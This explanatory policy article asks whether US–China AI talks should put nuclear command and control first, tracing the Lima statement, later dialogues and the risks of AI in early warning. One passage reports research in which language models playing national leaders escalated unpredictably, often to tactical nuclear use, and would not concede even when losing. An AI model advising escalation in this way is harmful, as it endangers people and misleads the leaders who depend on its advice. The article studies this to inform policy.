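# Should US–China AI talks put nuclear command and control first?

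## What have the United States and China agreed about AI and nuclear weapons?

The United States and China have talked on and off since 2023 about the dangers of AI, including its use in the systems through which a state would order a nuclear strike. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under President Donald Trump, the two governments have set up a new AI dialogue, and specialists disagree about whether nuclear command should come first on its agenda.

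### The terms

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the people, sensors, computers and links a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and pass on the order. Pranay Vaddi, who was senior director for arms control on Biden's National Security Council staff, included the president's advisers in his definition in a 2026 podcast interview, ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. He added that the system must also let a president bring forces home unused.

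Early warning is the first stage of NC3. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, radars track what is in the air, and analysts judge whether the attack is real. A long-range missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between the two countries, so leaders might have only minutes to decide how to respond. Decision support is software that summarises information for leaders or suggests options, for instance by working out which targets earlier strikes have destroyed.

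AI could be used at any of these points, and a rule about one doesn't cover the others. Chris McGuire, who worked on the question at the State Department and the White House, complained in the same interview that people misstate the US position as "no AI in NC3". He expects AI to greatly benefit early warning, but wants to reserve the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president.

Diplomats call talks between governments track 1. Track 2 talks, such as the dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, bring together scholars, former officials and retired officers. These participants cannot commit their governments, but they can try out definitions and proposals that officials are not ready to discuss.

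"Priority" also needs defining. It can mean that negotiators take up a subject first or that they give it most of their effort, and someone can consistently support one and oppose the other. Two governments might open with a short nuclear item because it looks easy to settle, then spend a year on the testing of commercial AI models. Or they might start with a telephone line for AI accidents and put their best people on nuclear command.

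### How the nuclear item got onto the agenda

The idea began in Washington as a statement about the United States alone. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired, recommended that the government state publicly that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons, and that it press Russia and China to do the same. McGuire, who had worked for the commission, told ChinaTalk that when he proposed such a statement at the White House in mid-2021, Defense Department officials reacted with something like "Okay, that's weird. Why would anyone do that?"

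The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government's main statement of nuclear policy, promised to keep a human "in the loop". McGuire thinks the sentence slipped in partly because officials were preoccupied with late and expensive weapons programmes and with Chinese and Russian pressure on allies. Britain and France adopted versions of the promise later that year, leaving China and Russia as the only recognised nuclear powers without such a commitment.

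When Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, they agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. They did not pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons or out of the control of nuclear warheads, although the *South China Morning Post* had reported a few days earlier that they would.

In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, said publicly that the United States, Britain and France had committed themselves to human control of nuclear weapons and would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia.

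The talks Woodside had promised took place in Geneva less than two weeks later, on 14 May. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led for the United States. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a delegation from civilian bodies, including the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. The Americans wanted to discuss the safety of advanced systems and China's misuse of AI, and had announced beforehand that they would not negotiate over their controls on technology exports. Yang's delegation protested against those controls, a central grievance for the Chinese side, and argued for the United Nations as the main forum for governing AI.

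That mismatch largely explains why the channel stalled. The US delegation wanted to discuss the technology's hazards but not the restrictions, which the Chinese delegation considered the main subject. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

### The Lima statement

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the White House's summary of the meeting, both leaders agreed that it was necessary to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

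The Lima statement is a single sentence that does not mention AI. The sentence before it concerns AI safety in general, and the one after concerns military AI. In the sentence on military AI, the leaders stressed the need to weigh the risks and to develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner". They therefore called for care with military AI in general, but set something closer to a rule only for the decision to use nuclear weapons.

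The Chinese government put the same nuclear commitment in its own readout. Vaddi saw that as the achievement, telling ChinaTalk that in US–China arms control it counts as a win to get "the same sentence on two readouts of a meeting". The readouts differ on much else. Xi used the meeting to list four red lines, including Taiwan, and to criticise American technology barriers, while the White House recorded Biden's intention to keep preventing advanced US technology from being used to undermine national security. The matching sentence has some significance because each side was otherwise free to describe the meeting as it liked.

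Officials who helped produce the affirmation have described it in modest terms from the beginning. Vaddi said the United States spent a couple of years trying to persuade China and got a much simpler and narrower text than its own 2022 promise. "I wouldn't call it an agreement," he said; he saw it as a shared intent. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the affirmation as a first for the two countries and a foundation for later work on nuclear risk. The leaders signed nothing, did not define "human control" or "decision", and arranged no way for either country to check the other's compliance.

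It was also, McGuire pointed out, unusual for the Chinese government to commit itself to anything on nuclear policy.

### The Chinese government's own position

China did not answer the American call of May 2024 with a declaration of its own that spring. Its nuclear diplomacy starts from a different promise, which it has made since its first nuclear test in 1964, that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons under any circumstances. It has urged the other nuclear powers to promise the same, and in July 2024 it proposed that the five recognised nuclear states negotiate a treaty on mutual no first use. The United States has never accepted a no-first-use rule.

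A promise of no first use limits when a state may use nuclear weapons, while a promise of human control limits who or what may decide to use them. A Chinese official could reasonably think that a country that has ruled out striking first has already dealt with the larger danger, and that Washington was asking for reassurance on a lesser issue while refusing to give it on the main one. American officials have long doubted that a promise of no first use would hold in a war, and nobody can verify it in peacetime. The same objection applies to a promise of human control, so it is hard to dismiss the first promise on those grounds and still place great value on the second.

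The United States and China held consultations on arms control and non-proliferation in Washington in November 2023, the first in several years. On 17 July 2024, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that it was suspending discussion of another round and blamed US arms sales to Taiwan. The suspension was still in place four months later, when the Lima statement was issued. Beijing was evidently willing to let its leader affirm one sentence about nuclear weapons without resuming arms control consultations.

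In November 2025 the Chinese government published a white paper on arms control, its first in many years. The paper restated China's no-first-use policy and grouped military AI with outer space and cyberspace as a new field that needs international rules. It called for countries, especially major powers, to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, which is close to the general sentence in the Lima readouts. This position fits China's preference for rules that cover every country and are negotiated at the United Nations, over bilateral commitments about its own forces.

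### From Geneva to Washington, 2025–2026

The Geneva channel lapsed when Trump took office in January 2025. AI returned to US–China discussions through trade. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, Xi named AI as one of several fields with good prospects for cooperation, along with anti-money laundering and infectious disease.

Trump went to Beijing in May 2026. That visit and the next one produced a new official description of the relationship, "constructive strategic stability". In arms control, strategic stability means that neither side sees an advantage in striking first with nuclear weapons. The leaders have used the phrase much more loosely, for a relationship that includes tariffs, Taiwan and drug enforcement, so it should not be taken to imply a nuclear agenda. In July, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian spoke of carrying out an important consensus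 on AI that the two leaders had already reached, according to Beijing News' *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026). If that consensus had a nuclear part, it does not appear in the terms that the governments wrote down in September.

The first official AI talks of Trump's second term took place that month, during the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. China's commerce ministry announced the talks and described them as the first AI dialogue under the "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, whereas the National Security Council and China's foreign ministry had been in charge of the Geneva talks. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents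 serious enough to threaten national security.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. He called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs on the technology, according to The Business Times' *Under human control* (2026). The visit nevertheless produced two AI agreements, and each government published its own version. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two side by side:

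| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its purpose | to exchange views on risks and benefits | the same |
| Next exchange | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
| Second agreement | a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
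| Nuclear weapons | not mentioned | not mentioned |

The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text keeps the ordinary term, and a foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China respected the American wording (赵, 2026, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*). The small difference over the date matters more. The American version says "by November", which would allow a meeting in October, while the Chinese version commits both sides to meeting in November.

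Neither government has defined an "incident", and the White House did not explain the word in its fact sheet, as Stan noted. A runaway cyberattack by an AI system would presumably qualify. It is a fairly important open question whether a false alarm from a missile-warning system would also qualify if AI had helped cause it. Like the nuclear hotline, to which some headlines compared it, the incident channel is a direct line between two rivals, but nothing in the published terms gives it a nuclear purpose.

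As a third outcome of the visit, the governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This relates more closely to nuclear danger, though it has no stated link to AI. Biden and Xi had also welcomed the return of high-level military contacts at their Lima meeting, including talks between theatre commanders. If a warning system failed during a confrontation over Taiwan, officers would probably use military lines before any channel that the Treasury had set up.

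Both governments spoke well of the new dialogue, within limits. China called it an "important pathway" (Anadolu Agency, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His warning does not rule out a bilateral understanding on nuclear command, but it is hard to reconcile with China's wish to settle military AI at the United Nations.

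### Shenzhen and what Bessent reported

On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, to advance the SI Dialogue. He said the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". That is the fullest public description of the dialogue's agenda, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports no nuclear item in it.

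Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached a broader agreement than the one in Lima. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. He counted this among the trip's main achievements.

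China's readout neither confirms nor contradicts him. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua attributed this statement to Xi and did not present it as something Trump had accepted. Taken literally, it covers weapons, but the report mentioned neither military AI nor nuclear weapons. The longer Chinese-language report, 杨 and 王's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), adds only that Trump named super intelligence, along with farm goods and energy, as an area for more cooperation. The only joint product Xinhua listed was a plan to write an action plan for the relationship.

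No joint text of the Shenzhen understanding has appeared, and almost all the evidence for it comes from one official's television interview. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

If Bessent described the understanding accurately, it would cover the decision to use nuclear weapons without naming it, since firing one is a major military action. It would also cover conventional strikes, for which the leaders at Lima had asked only for prudence. But it is weaker in another respect. The leaders at Lima spoke of human *control* over a decision, whereas Bessent spoke of humans being *involved* in decisions "that SI makes", and a person who approves a machine's choice in a few seconds is involved. The phrasing of a live interview should not be given too much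 weight, but it is the only phrasing available until somebody publishes a text. The single sentence from Lima remains the firmest statement the two governments have made about AI and nuclear weapons. The United States has not withdrawn it, at least in substance. In 2026, Vaddi cited a Pentagon spokesperson who confirmed that a human must stay in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons.

It is also unclear whether the SI Dialogue held its November session. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, five days after the leaders met, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the next round as set for that month. No public report of a session had appeared by early December. Officials may have met quietly, or may have treated the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange, though nothing in the Chinese readout suggests that. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in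 mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

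## Does human control of the launch decision reduce the danger?

Human control of the launch decision prevents a machine from firing nuclear weapons without a person's order. But a president could still order a strike because of a false warning, and many specialists worry more about that. The value of the Lima statement therefore depends largely on the steps before the decision, where AI is already in use or soon will be.

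### From sensor data to the order

The process starts with satellites and radars, which produce more data than analysts can read. Software has long helped with this. According to *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (Rautenbach, 2022), automation and basic AI have been part of nuclear weapons systems for decades. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) calls the existing early-warning systems semi-automated.

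Analysts then assess the threat. Sarah Mineiro, a space-security specialist, argued in *PONI Live Debate* (2025), hosted by the Washington think tank CSIS, that AI already processes images and signals for US missile warning and helps the systems that assess an attack.

Next, military staff prepare options for the president. In the United States, Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, does this. Its then commander, General Anthony Cotton, told senators in March 2025 that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" and keep AI subordinate to human authority (Shanahan, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, 2025). A year later, his successor called AI "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because it helps interpret vast streams of data (quoted in Daryl Kimball, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Arms Control Association,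 2026).

After the decision to launch, the order has to reach the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, says AI could monitor how well the communication links are working during a crisis.

It is hard to tell how much modern AI the American system contains. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or formal nuclear decision-making. Eight months earlier, Mineiro had called its presence there a plain fact. They probably meant different things by AI. Mineiro used a definition from US law that covers almost any machine that makes predictions or recommendations, and she admitted exaggerating her case a little for the debate. The commander's 2026 remark doesn't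 settle the matter either, since Strategic Command can use AI across its work without putting it into the warning system.

Even less is public about China. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes a growing Chinese network of satellites, long-range radars and radars that can detect stealth aircraft. The US government has claimed, citing China's new missile silos among other things, that China may be moving towards launch on warning, in which a state fires its missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's missile force, wrote in 2020 that China could already retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed.

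Su and colleagues found no direct link between AI and this build-up. But according to Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, the Chinese armed forces are interested in using AI for early warning and command, among other uses. If China adopts launch on warning, keeping its promise never to use nuclear weapons first will depend on the quality of its sensors, because a launch on a false warning would be a first strike.

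### Two wordings

In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in July 2022, in a working paper for the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep people in control of, and involved in, every action "critical to informing and executing" a state's decision to use nuclear weapons. Unlike the Lima statement, which appears in a passage about the risks of AI, the 2022 paper does not mention AI.

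| Step | Possible role of AI | Lima statement, 2024 | US, British and French formula, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | filtering satellite and radar signals | not covered | covered if critical to "informing" |
| Threat assessment | judging whether an attack is real | not covered | covered if critical to "informing" |
| Options | summarising data, suggesting responses | not covered | covered if critical to "informing" |
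| Decision | no known plans | covered | covered |
| Transmission | monitoring communication links | not covered | covered if critical to "executing" |

The 2022 formula is broader, but nobody has explained by how much. An analyst watching a screen counts as "involved", and the three governments have not listed the actions they consider critical. A strict reading would require human control over the software that filters satellite signals, and no military could filter those signals by hand at the necessary speed. On a loose reading, the formula adds little to Lima.

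The US government has not pushed for the broader wording everywhere. Shanahan notes that the State Department put nearly the same sentence into the draft of its declaration on responsible military AI, but the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

### Russia and the multilateral forums

Russia has no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons, and neither do India, Israel and North Korea, according to Su and colleagues. Western studies suggest that Russian experts broadly want people to stay in charge of nuclear use. According to an analysis from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, Russia uses or plans to use AI to improve its missile-warning system and make its nuclear control links more robust.

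Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, also treats receiving data on a ballistic missile launch as a key step towards nuclear use. A Russian promise in the Lima wording would not cover the machines that supply that data.

States without nuclear weapons have asked for more than human control of the launch decision. According to Anduiza's *Latin America's Long Game* (2026), Latin American governments want to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) altogether. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into NC3. More than 110 states voted for it, and the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against.

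On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons warned that AI in command and early-warning systems could raise nuclear risks and called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states stayed away from the meeting, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

Similar concerns came up in the preparations for the 2026 NPT Review Conference. One group of non-nuclear states, the Stockholm Initiative, listed design flaws, biased data and misuse as ways AI could contribute to nuclear use. Another group, which included Austria, warned of errors and faster escalation.

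The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which include nuclear and non-nuclear states, have had mixed results. The 2024 summit in Seoul produced a "Blueprint for Action" that included a point on human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the blueprint. China did not, although Xi affirmed the narrower Lima sentence two months later. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present backed the final declaration, and the United States and China both declined.

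### How a better warning system can still mislead

Nuclear attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm will be false, even if the warning system is very good. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and that the system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days without one. Over ten million days, there would be about 100 attacks, and the system would catch 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of alarms would be real.

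Suppose AI cuts false alarms tenfold, to about 1,000, while the number of real alarms stays at 99. About 9% of alarms would then be real. That is a great improvement, but an officer who believed an alarm would still usually be wrong.

The officer would also have more reason to believe the improved system. The old system would raise a false alarm about every three years, often enough to keep its operators sceptical, while the improved one would do so about every 27 years. Most officers would then see at most one false alarm in their careers, after decades in which the system had been right every day.

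In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty near Moscow, received an alert that five American missiles were on their way. He wondered why the United States would start a war with only five, and he knew that the satellite warning system was new and might not work properly. He reported a malfunction and was right. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who opposed Mineiro in the debate at CSIS, used the case to argue that people bring context which an AI system would lack. The case also suggests a limit to human control, since Petrov doubted the alert partly because the system was new. An officer who received the same alert from a system that had worked perfectly for 20 years might have passed it on.

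The calculation depends on the assumed chance of an attack, which is higher in a crisis. If that chance were 1 in 1,000 a day, an alarm from the old system would be real about half the time, and one from the improved system about 91% of the time. So better warning helps most in a crisis, when leaders are also most inclined to believe that an attack is under way.

Adding a second sensor can help more than improving the first. If a radar with the same error rates had to confirm the satellite's alarm, and the two never failed for the same reason, a double alarm would be real about 91% of the time, even at the original odds of 1 in 100,000. This is a strong argument for keeping sensors separate. If one AI model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a single mistake in the model could produce both alarms, so the second would not confirm the first. Yuan's list of factors that could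 influence nuclear use includes a related one, whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure.

### Evidence on people and on models

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Scharre's example was the 2003 Iraq war, when the highly automated Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Its operators were nominally in control but did not understand what the system was doing. In September 2026, CNN reported an incident during the war with Iran that involved AI and false intelligence about a Chinese ship. Keating (2026) draws a similar lesson from that incident in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*.

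Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The results also depended on how difficult the task was, how confident participants were in themselves, and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

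The experiment was large and its design was registered in advance, so the pattern is probably real for the general public. It gives some reason to think that training can help, and that a short course might do harm. But the participants were not missile-warning officers, who train for years, work in teams and follow fixed procedures. They also did not believe that millions of lives depended on their answers. Fear might make a real officer more careful, or more willing to let the machine decide, and the experiment cannot show which.

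Other studies are about the advice that models might give. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let five language models, all now very old, run simulated countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear use.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London repeated the exercise with much stronger models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in about 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attack was rare. No model surrendered or gave in fully to its opponent, even when losing. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, which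 is worrying because launch decisions always have a deadline.

Payne's results are evidence against the idea that more capable models will simply absorb the human reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but they are weak evidence about NC3. The models played heads of state, a role no government is known to plan to give a model. Payne wrote the game's rules and ladder of options, and the models may have treated it as a game. The exact percentage means little with only 21 games, and newer models have replaced all three. A more realistic worry is that staff officers will use a model to draft or rank options, and that the model's bias toward escalation will affect the list the president sees. To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare officers who work with a model to officers who work without one.

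### Would AI give leaders more time?

Mineiro argued mainly that AI strengthens human control by giving the president more time to think. If machines sort the data and work out flight paths faster, more of a missile's half-hour flight is left for the decision. She would allow AI in almost every part of NC3, except for the automatic release of weapons without human supervision. Rautenbach adds that machine learning could reduce human error and bias in a crisis, but he also warns that its flaws could raise the risk of nuclear use without anyone noticing.

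Critics doubt that the president would get the saved minutes. Kimball argued that faster processing allows faster operations, which may endanger human oversight of decisions and of the plans behind them. Speakers at a UN forum also warned that AI could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). The same software could lead to either outcome, depending on whether a state uses the extra minutes to check the warning or to launch sooner. Cotton's phrase "enable and accelerate decision-making" could describe either use.

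In January 2025, Scharre objected that AI is too unreliable for a task with no tolerance for failure. Models have improved enormously since then, and that general objection is weaker now. His narrower point, that nobody has data from a nuclear war on which to train or test a system, has held up better. Without such data, a system might perform well for years and fail in the one situation it was built for. Scharre's own view is less absolute than the position he had to defend in the debate. In 2024 he and Michael Depp wrote that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks, an argument they revisited in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026).

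### Rules beyond a human in the loop

If human control is not enough, governments could instead limit the overall risk of an accidental launch. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose a numerical ceiling, for example 1 in 10 million per year. They take the idea from nuclear power regulation, where engineers trace each chain of failures that could lead to an accident and multiply the probabilities along it.

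An accidental launch could begin with an AI system reporting a threat that isn't there. Other systems might correct the error, or operators might catch it by checking the source data. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a report occurs once in ten years, other systems miss 1 in 1,000 of these errors, operators miss 1 in 100 of those that remain, and a leader acts on 1 in 10 of the reports that get through. The annual risk of a leader acting on a false report is then 1 in 10 million. But if operators trust the AI so much that they miss half of the errors that reach them, the risk is fifty times higher, even with the same number of people in the loop.

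The proposal is attractive because it treats human control as a safeguard that can be strong or weak, which the Lima statement does not. The problem is that nobody knows the real numbers, and the human ones are the hardest to estimate. Saltini and Pan concede that the methods handle human and organisational failures poorly, and that governments may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence. They think trying would still be useful because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. That seems right, but it makes the ceiling more useful as a research programme than as a rule.

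Shanahan prefers to sort the uses of AI by risk. He sees clear value and little danger in warhead design, weapon safety and scientific research. He would leave the launch decision to humans, and considers automated launch authority well understood and relatively easy to ban. He is more worried about systems outside NC3, such as intelligence sensors, conventional weapons and the language models that analysts use for other work. Their errors could pass from one system to the next and reach a president who does not know that AI was involved. At a minimum, he wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

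Disclosure is more practical than a ceiling and would have few drawbacks, but it will be difficult to apply widely. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 NC3 systems, and many more systems feed into them.

### AI that threatens nuclear forces from outside

Some of the danger comes from AI used outside nuclear command. A state deters attack partly through its second strike, the weapons that would survive an attack and let it retaliate. For this, China and Russia rely on mobile missile launchers and submarines, which are safe only while they are hard to find. Su and colleagues warn that AI could help an enemy find and target them, even with conventional weapons. According to Yuan, Chinese analysts fear that American surveillance could do this. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government weapons laboratory, also argued for mobile land-based missiles because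 AI and better sensors might expose American submarines.

Other weapons could attack the warning system itself. In 2024 and 2025, Ukrainian AI-guided drones damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so an agreement among nuclear states about their own command systems would not have covered those attacks.

A government that fears it couldn't retaliate after a first strike can build more missiles, make them more mobile or adopt launch on warning. Of these, launch on warning leaves the least time to check an alarm, so a false alarm is most dangerous under it. American AI that tracks Chinese missile launchers could push Beijing toward launch on warning and so weaken human control there, even if China put no AI in its nuclear command and both governments kept the promise they made at Lima.

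## Why do some want nuclear command and control to come first?

Jiang Tianjiao, a security scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, thinks that Chinese and American experts should tell both governments that AI and nuclear weapons need to be "a priority in bilateral relations". He makes the case in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (Jiang, 2025). In Washington, Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler urged Trump to raise military AI in Beijing and suggested nuclear weapons as the place to begin, in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). Their case and that of the officials behind the Lima statement rest on roughly five premises:

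- A nuclear launch caused by AI would do extreme harm.
- Neither country gains from letting a machine launch.
- A promise of human control costs little and gives away no technology.
- The leaders of both countries have already endorsed it.
- An easy agreement on nuclear weapons can open the way to harder subjects.

### How well the premises hold

Nobody disputes how much harm a nuclear war would do. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues that a machine might have started one in three Cold War crises in which people held back. One is the Petrov case. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, almost all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on Soviet positions, but he chose a naval quarantine and a quiet bargain. The third crisis was Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983. NATO crews loaded dummy warheads onto aircraft, and Soviet commanders, who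 couldn't tell they were dummies, readied real ones. Leonard Perroots, an American general, advised against responding in kind.

A machine trained on the doctrine of the day might have recommended escalation each time, but this is guesswork. The commentary concedes that a very good AI might have shown restraint, and the dangerous advice over Cuba came from people. The cases also don't show how likely a government is to let a machine make the decision. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of that, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). So the size of the harm is a good reason to put nuclear weapons first only if the talks also deal with more likely causes of a mistaken launch.

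It is mostly true that neither side gains from an automated launch, and leaders have a selfish reason to agree. Jiang describes the purpose of human control as stopping "other people or machines" from making unauthorised decisions, which few rulers would oppose. But a government that fears a first strike could kill its leaders before they give an order might see some use in automatic retaliation, and Jiang notes that some experts already expect AI to make such a first strike possible. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) quotes one Chinese analysis that lists a greater "autonomous strike capability of nuclear weapons" among the ways to combine AI and nuclear technology, though as a possibility and not a recommendation. Some temptation to automate makes a promise of human control more valuable, because the promise would achieve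 nothing if no government ever wanted to break it.

The promise required little technical work but a fair amount of diplomacy. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) recalls more than a year of negotiation over the one sentence. He writes that Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China had to differ openly with Russia to agree. Sullivan has an interest in making his achievement look difficult, but the delay is real. Later steps would be harder to negotiate, because officials would have to disclose something about where their command systems use AI.

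Sullivan admitted in Lima that he had no assurance Trump would carry forward the leaders' endorsement. It seems to have lasted better in China, where Xi's approval gives scholars political cover and they regularly cite it when they propose further steps.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Many of the ideas for a next step come from people in one track 2 dialogue, between Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). In July 2019, after a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum, Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired CISS. They held the first round in Beijing that October. Fu led the Chinese team, and John Allen, a retired Marine general and then president of Brookings, led the American one. The two institutions had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial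 Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, described its methods in the 2025 Brookings webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States*. The teams kept the talks private at first and exchanged memos on how AI systems fail. He thought the memos were especially useful because a military that believes its rival is ignoring safety has an excuse to ignore it too.

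*Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) made public points of agreement from the first three rounds of talks, and nuclear launch was not among them. The teams had concentrated on which targets and data should be off limits to AI weapons, on human oversight, and on international norms. They took up nuclear weapons through fictional crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios in which nobody could tell which country had suffered the accident. Her first attempt already included AI and nuclear use; she had wondered whether the group was ready for that, and found that it was. Later games put Americans and Chinese on the same team.

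In spring 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported a common understanding that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese organisers' summary of the first nine rounds, CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), has no nuclear item. It lists lawyers, engineers, international relations scholars and two retired senior colonels on the Chinese team, plus "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

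The teams also compile parallel glossaries, in which each side explains how its country uses a term. They began with six terms, including "unmanned systems" and "human-machine interaction", and published the first entries in August 2024. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) had gained ten more by January 2026. Dong Ting of CISS said the teams discussed "meaningful human control" mainly to learn why their understandings differed. This work is directly relevant to the Lima statement, which does not define "human control", but it is slow. CISS's deputy director, Xiao Qian, noted in the webinar that the five recognised nuclear powers needed ten years to produce their own glossary of nuclear terms.

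### Did the dialogue lead to Lima?

The Brookings commentary on the Cold War crises says that five years of discussion in the dialogue laid the groundwork for what Biden and Xi agreed. The dates don't support a strong version of that claim, because the US government had already made the promise on its own in 2022. By June 2023 the White House was seeking a global accord that AI could never authorise nuclear use without a human in the loop, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. The dialogue first reported its own agreement in spring 2024.

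American participants may well have brought the idea from government to the dialogue. Colin Kahl, who later led their team, had been the Pentagon's under secretary for policy under Biden. He told the Brookings webinar that the agreement had "come to light" in the dialogue and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed the principle. This is more a claim that the dialogue came first than that it led to the endorsement. Sullivan credits official negotiation, and calls track 2 talks valuable but no substitute for talks between governments.

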